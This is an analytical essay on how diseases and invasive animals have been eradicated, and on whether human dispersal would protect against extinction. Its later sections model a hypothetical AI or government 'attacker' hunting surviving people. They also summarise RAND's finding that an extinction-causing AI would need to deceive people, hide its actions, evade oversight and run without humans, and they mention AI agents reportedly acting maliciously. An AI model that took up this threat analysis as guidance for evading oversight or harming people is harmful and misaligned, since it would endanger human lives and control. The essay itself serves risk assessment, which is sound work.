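Even when immunity is above the threshold, cases take time to die out. If each case leads to 0.8 new ones, 1,000 cases take about 31 rounds of infection to fall below one. For smallpox, with roughly two weeks between rounds, that is about 14 months. Meanwhile, babies are born without immunity. If 85 percent of people are immune and births add 4 percent to the population each year, immunity will fall below 80 percent about a year and a half after vaccination stops.

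### How vaccinators ended smallpox

Europe and North America had eliminated smallpox by the early 1950s, mainly through mass vaccination. The World Health Organization (WHO) made global eradication a goal in 1959 and began a much larger campaign in 1967. According to the history magazine Origins, the plan was to vaccinate more than 80 percent of people in the affected countries, then find and contain the remaining outbreaks.

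*Mass Vaccination and Surveillance/Containment in the Eradication of Smallpox* recounts that the American aid agency wanted a measles campaign in West Africa, and that the US Centers for Disease Control agreed to help if the campaign also covered smallpox. Mobile teams went from village to village with jet injectors, which force vaccine through the skin without a needle.

William Foege, an American doctor in eastern Nigeria, had meanwhile found a quicker method. When smallpox broke out near him in December 1966, he didn't have enough vaccine for everyone. He asked missionaries with radios to report where they saw cases, and vaccinated the people around each one. The outbreak soon ended. C. W. Dixon, a British doctor, had done something similar in Libya in the 1940s. He first vaccinated the people who shared a tent with a patient, and vaccinated those in neighboring tents only if he had vaccine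 to spare.

Teams elsewhere turned this into a routine:

1. Find a patient and keep him away from anyone who isn't immune.
2. Vaccinate his household, his neighbors and anyone else he has met since falling ill.
3. Watch those people until the time in which they could develop smallpox has passed.
4. Work out who infected him, and look for other cases there.

Vaccinators could move faster than the disease because symptoms took about twelve days to appear, patients rarely infected anyone before then, and a vaccination in the first few days after exposure usually still worked. Containing outbreaks this way also meant that a country didn't have to reach the 80 percent threshold. Suppose half the population is immune, so that each case would lead to 2.5 others. If a team prevents seven in ten of those, each case leads to only 0.75.

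D. A. Henderson, who led WHO's smallpox campaign, wrote in Healio (2013) that the disease had turned out to be much less contagious than many people believed, and that some colleagues wanted to stop mass vaccination and focus entirely on containment. He disagreed, pointing out that many countries had eliminated smallpox before the campaign began in 1967.

India's experience partly supports both sides. The country had vaccinated on an enormous scale for years, but smallpox persisted in the north. In autumn 1973 health workers began searching house to house, and the first searches found thousands of unreported cases. India had its last case in May 1975. Better detection was clearly the missing element, but earlier vaccination had probably reduced outbreaks to a number the teams could handle.

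The last person to catch smallpox naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia, in October 1977. Health workers kept searching for two more years, and WHO offered a reward of $1,000 for a confirmed case. The World Health Assembly declared smallpox eradicated in May 1980. The Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington, puts the cost of eradication at $23 million a year from 1967 to 1979, of which the affected countries paid about two-thirds.

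### Why smallpox was a good target

Several features of smallpox made this possible:

- Nearly everyone who caught it developed an obvious rash. Villagers could recognize it from a picture, and survivors' scars showed where it had been.
- It had no animal host, so a country that cleared its people had cleared the disease.
- Survivors were immune and did not go on carrying the virus.
- A single vaccination protected people for years and left a scar, so teams could see who had had it. The freeze-dried vaccine could also withstand tropical heat.
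- It spread slowly, mostly among people in close contact, which gave the teams time to arrive.

Cooperation mattered too. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign during the Cold War. These biological advantages would have been of little use without access to the villages.

### Rinderpest

Rinderpest, or cattle plague, was eventually eradicated, but only after a resurgence. From 1962 to 1976, African governments and foreign donors vaccinated cattle across much of the continent and reduced the disease to a few pockets. Many governments then let vaccination and monitoring lapse. In the early 1980s, rinderpest spread across Africa again, killing hundreds of thousands of cattle in Nigeria alone.

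The next campaign used a vaccine that lasted for weeks without refrigeration, so trained herders could carry it on foot into areas where vets couldn't work. One dose protected an animal for life. But the last strain in East Africa made cattle only mildly ill, so vets also had to look for it in blood samples. The tests couldn't distinguish vaccinated animals from infected ones, so countries eventually had to stop vaccinating to find out whether the virus had gone. Kenya detected the last known outbreak, in wild buffalo, in 2001, and international agencies declared rinderpest eradicated in 2011.

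Buffalo and other wild animals caught rinderpest from cattle but couldn't sustain it for long on their own. An animal host therefore doesn't rule out eradication if the disease dies out in that host once reintroduction stops.

### Malaria

In 1955, WHO began a campaign to eradicate malaria. It relied mainly on DDT, an insecticide that workers sprayed on the inside walls of houses. Mosquitoes that had bitten someone rested on the walls and died before the parasite inside them had developed far enough to infect anyone else. After a few years of spraying, most of the parasites in people were supposed to die out.

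The malaria eradication campaign worked in Europe and parts of Asia and the Americas, but it largely left out tropical Africa, where malaria was worst. Estimates of R0 in some African villages run into the hundreds, and at R0 = 100 a campaign would have to block 99 percent of transmission. Many adults there also carried the parasite without feeling ill. Elsewhere, one form of the parasite could lie dormant in the liver and cause a new attack months or years later.

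Sri Lanka recorded only 17 malaria cases in 1963, and the government stopped spraying soon afterward. In 1969 the country had more than half a million cases. India brought its cases down to about 100,000 a year in the mid-1960s, but by 1976 it had over six million. Mosquitoes had become resistant to DDT, and the United States had cut back its funding. WHO gave up the goal of rapid worldwide eradication in 1969.

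### Polio

In 1988, when polio was paralyzing about 350,000 people a year, WHO and its partners began a campaign to eradicate it. They have since eradicated two of the three types of wild virus. According to VOA's *WHO reports six more polio cases in Afghanistan* (2026), those eradications were declared in 2015 and 2019. Only type 1 still circulates, in Afghanistan and Pakistan.

| Wild polio cases | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 so far |
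|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | 25 | 21 | 42 (to 25 October) |
| Pakistan | 74 | 31 | 11 (to 1 December) |

Afghanistan and Pakistan have had at least 53 polio cases in 2026, already one more than in all of 2025. The Afghan figures come from a WHO bulletin reported in ABC Color's *Los talibanes vacunan a 12,8 millones de niños contra la polio* (2026), and Pakistan's latest count of 11 comes from IANS's *Pakistan reports 11th polio case in 2026 from Khyber Pakhtunkhwa* (2026). The Afghan health ministry has reportedly questioned some of the country's 42 cases (Khaama Press, *Afghanistan Reports Six New Polio Cases, 2026 Total Reaches 42*, 2026).

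Polio is much harder to find than smallpox because it paralyzes only about one in 200 people it infects, and most of the rest have mild symptoms or none. Forty-two paralyzed children suggest more than 8,000 infections. Health workers also look for the virus in sewage. Khaama Press' *Afghanistan Records 4 New Polio Cases as 2026 Total Rises to 19* (2026) reports results up to August. Pakistan had only three paralysis cases but 118 positive sewage samples, while Afghanistan had 19 cases and 58 positive samples. Sample counts also depend on how many sites a country tests, but Pakistan's low number of cases doesn't mean the virus has nearly gone.

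The Taliban stopped house-to-house polio vaccination in autumn 2024. Families now have to take their children to mosques and other fixed sites. An adviser in Kabul told VOA, in *Polio vaccination campaign begins in Afghanistan, as cases surge* (2026), that displaced, returning and nomadic children are more likely to go unvaccinated. Cases fell slightly in 2025, the first full year of the ban, then doubled in 2026. The delay is consistent with a growing number of unvaccinated children, though malnutrition and a shortage of female vaccinators may also have contributed.

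Polio vaccinators in Pakistan still go door to door, though armed men sometimes attack them. In the first four days of November 2026, gunmen kidnapped four polio workers and a team supervisor in separate incidents and killed two police officers on their way to guard a team. Arab News' *Pakistan to launch last nationwide polio vaccination campaign of this year* (2026) reports that some parents refuse the vaccine because militants tell them it is a Western plot to make Muslim children infertile. Even so, Pakistan has reduced its polio cases from an estimated 20,000 in 1994.

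The vaccine has also caused outbreaks. The oral version contains a weakened live virus, which can pass from child to child where few are immune and, over many months, regain the ability to paralyze. WHO's weekly table, *Polio Global update* (2026), lists 80 cases of vaccine-derived type 2 and nine of type 3 by 12 August, about four times the number of wild cases. The type 2 total was 448 in 2024 and 228 in 2025.

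Vaccine-derived polio makes it harder to decide when to stop oral vaccination. In 2016 health authorities removed type 2 from the routine oral vaccine because the wild form was gone and the vaccine was the only remaining cause of type 2 polio. But vaccine-derived virus was still circulating in some places, and children born after the change had little protection against it.

### Guinea worm

Guinea worm is a parasite that people catch mainly by drinking pond water. About a year later, a worm up to a meter long comes out through the skin, usually on the leg. If the patient steps into a pond to ease the pain, the worm releases larvae into the water. No vaccine or medicine exists, so the eradication campaign tries to block each step of transmission with water filters, a larvicide for ponds, and care that keeps patients out of the water until the worm is gone.

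This has worked well in people. The Carter Center, the charity that leads the campaign, reports in *10 Guinea Worm Cases Reported Last Year, Lowest on Record* (2026) that human cases fell from about 3.5 million a year in 1986 to ten in 2025. Its *Guinea Worm Wrap-Up #331* (2026) gives a provisional count of one human case between January and April 2026.

Guinea worm infects animals, chiefly dogs, as well as people. Cameroon had no human cases in 2025 but 445 infected animals, according to Fox 26 Houston's *Ancient disease poised to become second ever to be eradicated* (2026). The Carter Center reports that worms from people, dogs and cats along the border between Cameroon and Chad belong to one population, so eliminating the disease in people alone can't end it. WHO declared Cameroon free of Guinea worm in 2007 but listed the country as endemic again in April 2026.

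Campaigners can reduce Guinea worm infections in animals, mostly by getting owners to tie up their dogs and bury fish waste. Cameroon had 88 infected animals in the first four months of 2026, down from 250 a year earlier. Chad cut infections in dogs by 92 percent between 2020 and 2025, according to the Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Wrap-Up #327* (2026). But in November 2026, Alwihda Info's *Tchad : ver de Guinée au Moyen-Chari* (2026) reported that animal infections were rising again in one Chadian province after several years of decline. Infections are harder to reduce in wild animals, such as Ethiopia's baboons, because campaigners can't tie them up.

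War and lack of money are the other obstacles. The Carter Center considers insecurity the main barrier to eliminating Guinea worm in Mali. In November 2026 WHO reported, in a release carried by allAfrica (2026), that resources for neglected tropical diseases, including Guinea worm, were 30 percent below pre-COVID-19 levels. Sudden cuts had disrupted the search for cases in some programs.

### Finding every chain

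| Disease | What made it hard to find or stop | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | Unreported outbreaks | Last natural case in 1977 |
| Rinderpest | Mild cases, remote herds | Last known outbreak in 2001 |
| Malaria | Silent carriers, resistant mosquitoes, lost funding | WHO dropped the goal in 1969 |
| Polio | Silent infection, missed children, vaccine-derived virus | At least 53 wild cases in 2026 |
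| Guinea worm | Dogs and wild animals, war | One human case in January–April 2026 |

A distributed population that replaces its losses quickly can therefore still reach zero. Step 4 of the argument against paralysis is right that such populations regrow, but smallpox and rinderpest did so for centuries and were still eradicated. These diseases had no center to attack, so vaccinators looked for every remaining chain of infection and cut each one faster than it could start another, which required access to practically every village. In this respect they were a total attacker, unlike the stalled campaigns, in which some infections were always undetected or out of reach.

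A virus can't plan, which makes diseases easier targets than people in one important way. Smallpox couldn't change how it spread in anticipation of where vaccinators would go next. Evolution can have a similar effect, as when mosquitoes became resistant to DDT, but resistance took years to develop and arose in only some eradication campaigns.

As a disease becomes rarer, each case requires more work. By August, Afghan health workers had investigated 4,325 people with sudden paralysis and confirmed 19 cases of wild polio. Ethiopia found only one Guinea worm patient in early 2026, a woodcutter who had drunk from ponds that baboons also used. A team then interviewed 13,056 people and checked over 1,100 dogs and cats. They found no other infection, and they still don't know whether the same ponds infected anyone else.

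Uncertainty about whether a disease is gone makes it tempting to end an eradication campaign too soon. Chad reported no cases of Guinea worm for about ten years, until health workers found ten in 2010. Two years later they realized that dogs were infected too.

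## Removing invasive animals down to the last one

Unlike the smallpox virus, a goat can learn to avoid the people trying to kill it, so invasive animals are a closer comparison with people than diseases are, though still a loose one. Campaigns against invasive animals have also succeeded far more often than campaigns against diseases, mostly on islands, where conservationists try to remove the rats, cats and goats that sailors brought.

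### Five conditions

Bomford and O'Brien, in *Eradication of Australia's Vertebrate Pests*, set out the conditions for success in the mid-1990s. They drew partly on the work of John Parkes, a New Zealand ecologist who had studied the removal of goats from islands. Apart from a requirement that the benefits justify the cost, their conditions are:

1. Hunters remove animals faster than the survivors can replace them, however few are left.
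2. No animals arrive from outside.
3. Every animal that could breed is at risk.
4. Hunters can detect the survivors even when there are very few.
5. The public and the authorities support the campaign until the end.

They considered the first three essential and used the others to decide whether eradication was worth trying. Landcare Research, the New Zealand institute where Parkes worked, later divided its own rules in a similar way.

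Hunters often meet the first condition at the start of a campaign but not near the end. Feral goats can increase by 75 percent a year, so hunters have to kill 1 − 1/1.75, or 43 percent, of them each year to keep the number steady. Removing the goats from Raoul Island, which covers only 29 square kilometers, took 12 years. Each year's survivors had learned to avoid hunters and dogs, and the plants grew back and hid them, so the removal rate h in the growth model fell as the herd shrank. With more to eat, the goats also doubled their birth rate.

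The second condition failed in California, which by the mid-1980s had "eradicated" the oriental fruit fly 15 times. In an Australian nature reserve, rangers apparently removed every fox for about 18,000 Australian dollars, but then had to spend about 16,000 a year poisoning foxes on the surrounding land to keep young ones from moving in. How far a species travels may matter more than how fast it breeds. Britain got rid of muskrats and coypus, which breed quickly but don't spread far. It failed to eradicate mink, which breed more slowly and travel much further.

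The third condition fails if one method can't reach every animal. If some rats inherit resistance to a poison, using only that poison leaves the resistant rats alive. Hunters with dogs have pursued goats in New Zealand's Egmont National Park since 1925. *Feral goat control in Egmont National Park, New Zealand* (Forsyth, Hone and colleagues, 2003) reports that kills fell from seven per hunter per day in 1961 to less than one by 1986, but the goats were still there in 1999. The researchers thought the main obstacle to eradication was doubt about whether hunters could put every goat at risk.

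People running an eradication campaign can't know when to stop unless they can detect survivors. In January 1989 Britain's agriculture minister announced that the campaign against coypus, large South American rodents, had succeeded and was over, but he told Parliament that nobody could be certain the animal was extinct (Hansard, 1989). That December, trappers caught one more, an old male (Atkinson, *Precision Extinction*).

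Eradication campaigns can lose support in several ways. When the US Navy began shooting goats from helicopters on San Clemente Island, off California, a group called Give Our Animals Time sued, and the Navy had to switch to nonlethal methods that didn't work, though it eventually cleared the island. Hunters also lose their jobs when they succeed, so the coypu campaign offered its trappers a bonus of up to three times their annual salary for finishing, according to Shooting UK.

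### Rats, goats and coypus

| Campaign | Area | Animals removed | Years | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rats and mice, South Georgia | 1,068 km² | Not known | 2011–2015 | £7.5 million |
| Goats, Santiago, Galápagos | 585 km² | 79,579 | 2001–2006 | About $6 million |
| Goats, Isabela, Galápagos | 4,588 km² | 62,818 | 2004–2006 | $4.1 million |
| Coypus, eastern England | 5,379 km² | 34,822 | 1981–1989 | About €5 million |

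South Georgia is a mountainous British island near Antarctica where rats had eaten most of the nesting birds. Helicopters spread poisoned bait over all the ground where rodents lived. The area was too large to cover in one season, but glaciers that rats can't cross run down to the sea and divide the island into sections. Martin, who directed the project, explains in *Leading the way to Marion* that this let his team clear one section and return two years later to clear the next. The glaciers were retreating, so a later campaign might not have had these barriers.

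More than two years after the last baiting, a team spent six months looking for survivors with three dogs and over 4,600 detection devices, according to GSGSSI's *Eradication Projects / Rats & Mice*, an account by the island's government. The team found none, and the government declared the island free of rodents in May 2018. In *Rodent eradication scaled up*, Martin and Richardson describe one earlier scare, when a single rat left tracks in the snow at the main base, years after the baiting there and within days of two ships unloading. They think the rat probably came off one of the ships.

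On the Galápagos island of Isabela, hunters shot most of the goats from helicopters. By January 2005 goats had become scarce, so over the next three months the hunters released more than 700 "Judas goats", which wore radio collars. Goats look for company, so the collared ones found the remaining herds and the hunters followed the signal. Carrion, Donlan and colleagues (2011), in *Archipelago-Wide Island Restoration in the Galápagos Islands*, report that hunters shot 3,439 goats that were with a Judas goat. The hunters killed the last goat in the north of the island in December 2005, though a few survived in the south, which has a town.

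People then started putting goats back. Some fishermen wanted a source of meat, and others wanted to pressure the national park in a dispute over fishing permits. Someone released six goats on Santiago in 2009, three years after officials had declared it clear, and finding and removing them cost over $32,000.

The English coypu campaign relied on cage traps and only 24 trappers, and hard winters helped by killing the young. Italy has done much worse against the same animal. *Population control of coypu Myocastor coypus in Italy compared to eradication* (Panzacchi, Bertolino and colleagues, 2007) reports that Italians removed 220,688 coypus between 1995 and 2000, with an average of 789 people authorized to remove them each year. The coypus continued to spread, even though Italians removed nearly twice as many in 2000 alone as the English had in their whole campaign.

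Italy wasn't attempting eradication, and its provinces removed about half as many coypus per square kilometer as England did in 1981. Rivers and canals also mattered because they connected the populations. Panzacchi and colleagues compare two local campaigns of similar intensity. One eventually removed every coypu from an isolated lake. The other, in a wetland connected to the Po delta, did not change the number of coypus because others kept moving in.

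### What the last survivors cost

The first 78,600 or so goats on Santiago cost around $50 each to remove. The last 1,000 cost $2 million, or $2,000 each, and the final few cost more than $10,000 each. On Raoul Island, hunters spent 1,000 working days on the last goat.

The cost of killing each goat would rise even if the animals learned nothing. Suppose a team searches an island at random and finds and kills 10 percent of the goats each month. It kills 1,000 in a month when there are 10,000, but only one when there are ten. Wages and fuel cost the same in both months, so each goat costs a thousand times more to kill when ten are left. As the cost per goat rises and the damage from goats falls, the funder may be tempted to stop while there are still enough goats to breed. Judas goats reduce the cost because they do much of the searching.

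Despite this, most island campaigns succeed. In *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication as a key island restoration tool*, Spatz, Holmes and colleagues (2022) compiled 1,550 eradication attempts on 998 islands since 1872. Of the 1,227 attempts included in their success rate, 88 percent succeeded. This rate excludes 167 cases in which the animals came back, and counting those as failures lowers it to about 78 percent. For inhabited islands, the researchers report a success rate of 82 percent.

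These rates come from places where managers thought eradication could succeed. The median island cleared of rats covered only about ten hectares. People are also less likely to report failures than successes. Bomford and O'Brien knew of no case where people had eradicated a well-established introduced vertebrate from a continent.

### The Allee effect

In the growth model, each survivor breeds fastest when the population is small. The American ecologist Warder Clyde Allee noticed in the 1930s that the opposite can happen. Animals in a sparse population may fail to find mates, or may be too few to hunt together or watch for predators. If this effect is strong enough, the population shrinks on its own once it falls below a threshold A.

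The model can include this by multiplying its growth term by (1 − A/N), which becomes negative when N is less than A. In the earlier example, an attacker gave up after 20 years with 250 survivors left, and the population then grew back to 9,000. If A is 300, the same 250 survivors die out in a little under four years without further attack.

The Allee effect helps an eradicator most when the animals need one another and the survivors are too scattered to meet. It helps less with goats, which are good at finding one another, and hardly at all with rats if one pregnant female can start a new colony. Bomford and O'Brien warn that nobody knows the threshold for most pests and that a single fertile pair may sometimes be enough for recovery. An eradicator who stops early and relies on the effect therefore risks letting the population recover.

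### The New World screwworm

The New World screwworm is a fly that lays its eggs in the wounds of living animals, where the larvae eat the flesh. Females usually mate only once, so a female that mates with a sterile male leaves no offspring. Edward Knipling, an entomologist at the US Department of Agriculture, realized that he could use this against the flies. He and his colleagues bred screwworms in factories, sterilized them with radiation and released them.

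This creates an artificial Allee effect. Suppose there are a million wild females and as many wild males, and each female that mates with a fertile male has five daughters that survive to breed. The table compares releasing nine million sterile males in every generation with an insecticide that kills 90 percent of the wild flies before they mate:

| Generation | Wild females, sterile males | Wild females, insecticide |
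|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| 2 | 132,000 | 250,000 |
| 3 | 9,500 | 125,000 |
| 4 | 50 | 62,500 |
| 5 | 0 | 31,250 |

At first, one male in ten is fertile, but by the third generation only about one in a thousand is. As the target becomes rarer, hunting becomes less efficient and releasing sterile males becomes more efficient.

The method cleared screwworms from the Caribbean island of Curaçao in 1954 and from Florida by 1959. The United States had its last homegrown outbreak of that era in 1982. Mexico was free of the fly by 1991, and Panama by 2006. South America still had screwworms, so the United States and Panama kept releasing sterile flies along the Colombian border to stop the pest from returning.

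That barrier failed. Cases in Panama rose from a few dozen a year to more than 6,000 in 2023, and the fly then spread through Central America, reaching southern Mexico in November 2024. By September 2025 it had reached Nuevo León, less than 70 miles from Texas, and the United States had stopped importing Mexican cattle. Illegal cattle shipments probably carried the fly much faster than it could fly. The region also had only one sterile-fly factory, in Panama, which could produce about 100 million flies a week. A factory in Mexico had once made several times as many but had closed. Mexico and the United States planned to open another in southern Mexico in 2026, and the United States planned a larger one in Texas.

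The screwworm campaign shows that eradication can work across much of a continent, but the American campaign against imported fire ants shows that success can't be assumed. From 1957 the US government spread insecticides over large parts of the South, first as sprays and granules, then as a poisoned bait. When it stopped using the bait in the late 1970s, the ants occupied far more land than they had at the start. The poison also killed native ants that competed with fire ants, and fire ants were often the first to return to treated land.

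### From animals to people

People breed much more slowly than any of these animals. A goat herd growing at 75 percent a year recovers from losing half its members in about 15 months. A human population growing at 3 percent a year, a fast rate for people, would take about 23 years. A much lower rate of loss could therefore keep a human population shrinking. People are also easier to detect than rats under a pile of rocks, because they need food and water every day, light fires, wear paths and use devices that send out signals.

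But people can work out how a hunter finds them and change what they do. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese army officer, hid on the small Philippine island of Lubang from 1945 to 1974 because he didn't believe that the Second World War had ended. He and his three companions dismissed leaflets announcing the peace as an enemy trick. One companion surrendered in 1950, and search parties or police shot the other two, in 1954 and 1972. Onoda came out only after his old commander came to the island and ordered him to. The searchers were less determined than hunters would have been, since they mostly wanted to bring the men home. The case also shows the weakness of hiding, because the men had to raid farms for food and could not replace those they lost.

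Goats follow a collared goat because they don't suspect it. People might be suspicious of a newcomer, but survivors who distrust every stranger will also find it harder to trade, marry or rebuild.

The condition that there is no immigration holds for humanity as a whole, because nobody can arrive from another planet. It doesn't hold for any one region, because people can cross the glaciers and seas that stop rats. In this they are more like mink than coypus. An attacker that cleared one region would have to guard it or keep coming back.

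Probably the biggest difference between people and invasive animals is that people can also cooperate to strike back. Eradicators often rely on a few machines, supply bases and specialists, so they can be vulnerable to strategic paralysis themselves. The defense against screwworms depended on one factory. On South Georgia, a storm damaged two of the project's three helicopters before the last season's baiting began, and the rats had no way to attack the third. No invasive animal has ever exploited such a weakness, which is one reason the 88 percent success rate can't be applied to people.

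Other differences favor the attacker. The managers on South Georgia had to protect penguins and drinking water, but an attacker might not care what else it destroyed. Courts, voters and budgets have stopped many campaigns against invasive animals, but they might not stop a hostile government or AI. The attacker would still need fuel, repairs and replacement machines for as long as the hunt lasted.

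The increasing effort needed to find survivors matters most to an attacker that wants to leave nobody alive. An attacker that only wanted to end resistance could ignore a few thousand people in hiding, as long as they couldn't threaten it.

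## Whether dispersal protects humanity from extinction

Killing every human would be far harder than clearing an island of goats, because more than eight billion people live on every continent and in almost every climate. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by RAND researchers Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, examines whether an AI could do it.

### The RAND study

Michael Vermeer describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, plentiful and dispersed. One convincing counterexample would disprove it. The researchers counted only the death of every human as extinction, not the collapse of society, and they asked whether an AI could succeed, leaving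 aside whether it would try.

They looked for a counterexample in three hazards. The conclusions below come from Vermeer's article and from passages of the report that appear in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

| Hazard | General conclusion |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way for an AI to cause extinction; some people would probably survive even the use of every weapon |
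| Pandemics | The team couldn't tell whether extinction was likely and couldn't rule it out |
| Deliberate heating of the planet | A true extinction threat, though AI's part in it is unclear |

The hypothesis therefore fared poorly. The researchers themselves called deliberate heating "a potential falsification". Dispersal protects people well against nuclear weapons, because there are too few to hit everywhere people live. It helps in a pandemic if some communities cut themselves off in time. It hardly helps against such heating, because everyone shares one atmosphere. Vermeer doesn't think ordinary climate change could cause extinction, because people could move as far as the poles if they had to.

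The team also concluded that an AI would fail unless it had four things:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, and to hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to keep operating without humans to maintain it

The last of these matters most for dispersal. After a catastrophe killed the people who were easiest to reach, an AI would still have to deal with isolated groups, but nobody would be left to run power stations or repair its computers. According to The Sociable, the researchers thought the infrastructure AI now depends on would almost certainly shut down. This protection comes from AI's need for people rather than from where they live, so it will weaken if machines learn to run and repair power stations and factories by themselves.

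Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's judgment that current systems can't cause humanity to lose control. They would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Axios adds that AI agents have recently acted maliciously on their own, so some of these abilities may already exist in weaker forms.

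The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, objects in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) that RAND gave no reason why a future AI would limit itself to the three hazards RAND studied. A reader commented on the article that critics should describe a method RAND had missed. The request is reasonable, but people's failure to think of another method is only weak evidence that none exists. RAND's finding that extinction would have to be deliberate also applies only to those three hazards.

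### What 800,000 survivors would need

Vermeer points out that even a disease that killed 99.99 percent of the world's 8.2 billion people would leave more than 800,000 alive. He thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. A catastrophe would have to kill all but one person in 1.6 million to leave only 5,000.

The survivors' prospects would depend heavily on where they were. If the catastrophe killed people at random, a town of 10,000 people would have about one survivor, and most villages would have none. If the 820,000 survivors were spread evenly over all the land outside Antarctica, they would be about 13 kilometers apart, and many would never find anyone else. If the catastrophe instead spared a large island, all 820,000 might be living together with farms, doctors and schools.

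A catastrophe could therefore cause extinction without killing everyone directly. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, it would have to kill virtually everyone across all the environments where people live and leave the survivors unable to support themselves or have children. People would also have to fail to learn about the threat and respond in time.

A minimum viable population is the smallest population likely to last. One definition, from *Biological Effects of Gamma-Ray Bursts*, requires a 99 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years, or an extinction risk of about 1 in 100,000 each year. Small populations may die out because of inbreeding, a lack of genetic variety, or bad luck. In a group of twelve people, for example, one illness might kill the only two women young enough to have children.

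Ian Franklin suggested in 1980 that a population needs an effective size of at least 50 to stay healthy in the short term. Effective size measures how fast a population loses genetic variety, and it is usually smaller than a head count. If M men and W women have children,

effective size = 4MW ÷ (M + W)

A group of 10 men and 90 women has an effective size of (4 × 10 × 90) ÷ 100, or 36. A population loses roughly 1 ÷ (2 × effective size) of its genetic variety in each generation. At an effective size of 50, it loses 1 percent per generation and about 18 percent over 20 generations, or some 500 years for people.

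Other estimates are much higher. In 2007, Traill, Bradshaw and Brook found a median of about 5,000 across many species, according to *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (2017). In 2011, Curtis Flather and colleagues objected that estimates vary too much, even within a species, for any one number to serve as a rule.

Researchers who plan starships have estimated how many people an isolated group needs to survive, because a crew on a voyage lasting centuries couldn't recruit newcomers. *World ships* (2020) compares their estimates. Frédéric Marin's is below a hundred, but it depends on strict rules about who has children with whom. The anthropologist John Moore also thought small groups could last, because in the past they could usually move when local resources failed, and other groups carried on if one died out. Cameron Smith preferred figures in the thousands because he expected a disaster to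 strike any closed group eventually, and its members would have no "geographical reserve" to move to.

In 1961, a volcano erupted beside the village on Tristan da Cunha, a remote island in the South Atlantic. All 260 or so islanders moved to Britain, and most went home two years later. The eruption might have killed them all if they had had no ship to leave on and no country to take them in.

Tasmania offers some evidence that a few thousand people can last much longer. After the sea cut the island off from mainland Australia, probably 3,000 to 6,000 people lived there for about 10,000 years without outside contact. At some point they stopped making bone tools and eating fish. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich thinks this happened because small populations lose difficult skills, while others think the Tasmanians no longer needed those skills. But the Tasmanians already knew how to live off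 their island, whereas survivors from a modern city would have to learn to grow food while their supplies ran out.

Recovery would also take a long time. A group of 5,000 growing by 1 percent a year would need about 1,400 years to reach eight billion, or almost 500 years at 3 percent. The RAND researchers warned, in a passage The Sociable quotes, that even if a viable population survived, the risk of extinction could remain high because that population would be "far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe".

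History offers little guidance on losses of this size, because no known society has recovered from losing 9,999 of every 10,000 people. Europe recovered from the Black Death, which killed perhaps a third to half of its people in the 14th century, but at least half of the population survived, with its tools, animals and written records.

### Evidence for each step from harm to extinction

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that evidence of serious harm is not evidence of extinction. They divide a typical route to a permanent loss, such as extinction, into steps:

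1. An AI, or someone using one, starts a dangerous process.
2. The process has serious effects in the real world.
3. Those effects spread widely.
4. People fail to stop them.
5. A catastrophe affects the whole of civilization.
6. Efforts to preserve or restore what is left also fail.
7. The loss becomes permanent.

Each step needs its own explanation, including why nothing blocked it. An AI's high score on a scientific test may be relevant to what it could start, but it doesn't show whether isolated communities could feed themselves afterward. The network models of Buldyrev and colleagues show how failures can spread, which is relevant to step 3 but not to extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki write that past disasters prove neither that recovery is certain nor that it is impossible.

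Their probability formula, applied to extinction alone, is

P(extinction) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(extinction without such a catastrophe)

where Q is the chance that humanity avoids extinction if the catastrophe happens. Suppose two people agree that the chance of a catastrophe is 10 percent. One thinks Q is 98 percent and the other thinks it is 80 percent. The first term is then 0.2 percent for one and 2 percent for the other, so they differ tenfold about extinction while agreeing about the catastrophe. The last term covers slow processes that never produce a single great disaster.

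Dividing a route into steps can make the danger look smaller than it is. There are six transitions between the seven steps, and if each had an independent 50 percent chance of happening, the chance of all six would be about 1.6 percent. But one failure may weaken several defenses at once. If the first transition has a 50 percent chance and each of the other five then has a 90 percent chance, the chance of all six is about 30 percent. Sienicki and Sienicki allow for this, since the institutions and infrastructure that could stop a disaster may also be needed for recovery. They don't estimate any of these probabilities, so their analysis is more useful for finding gaps in an argument than for deciding how worried to be.

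### The four premises of the dispersal argument

The argument that dispersal protects humanity from extinction has four premises:

1. People live in many places that can survive independently.
2. No single cause can reach all of those places.
3. Nobody will keep pursuing the survivors.
4. The planet will remain habitable.

#### Independent locations

People live in many places, but far fewer of those places could survive alone. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of regional resilience, identifies large islands such as New Zealand and Australia as good refuges. They are hard to reach and can close their borders, and the surrounding sea moderates temperature changes. But a refuge also needs to produce its own food, and even an island that does may soon run short of fuel and medicine if it can't make them. Cities depend on a continuous supply of food from elsewhere. Small islands such as Tuvalu are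 remote but usually have economies too small to be self-sufficient, and tsunamis and rising seas threaten them.

The number of inhabited places therefore overstates humanity's protection. An island with farms and an oil refinery may still import the refinery's spare parts.

#### No common cause

Refuges that share a weakness can fail together, like the hospital generators that draw from one fuel tank. If there is a 1 percent chance of an event that would destroy every refuge, adding more refuges of the same kind can't bring the risk of losing them all below 1 percent.

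*Impact of the Tambora volcanic eruption of 1815 on islands* cites climate studies suggesting that if a nuclear war or a large eruption blocked sunlight around the world, the effects would differ greatly between regions. Southern island nations might suffer less than countries on the large northern landmasses.

Isolation can also keep a disease out. During the 1918 influenza pandemic, American Samoa kept ships under strict quarantine and recorded no deaths from influenza. Western Samoa, a short voyage away, admitted a ship with sick passengers and lost about a fifth of its people. But American Samoa had warning, and nobody was deliberately trying to bring the disease in.

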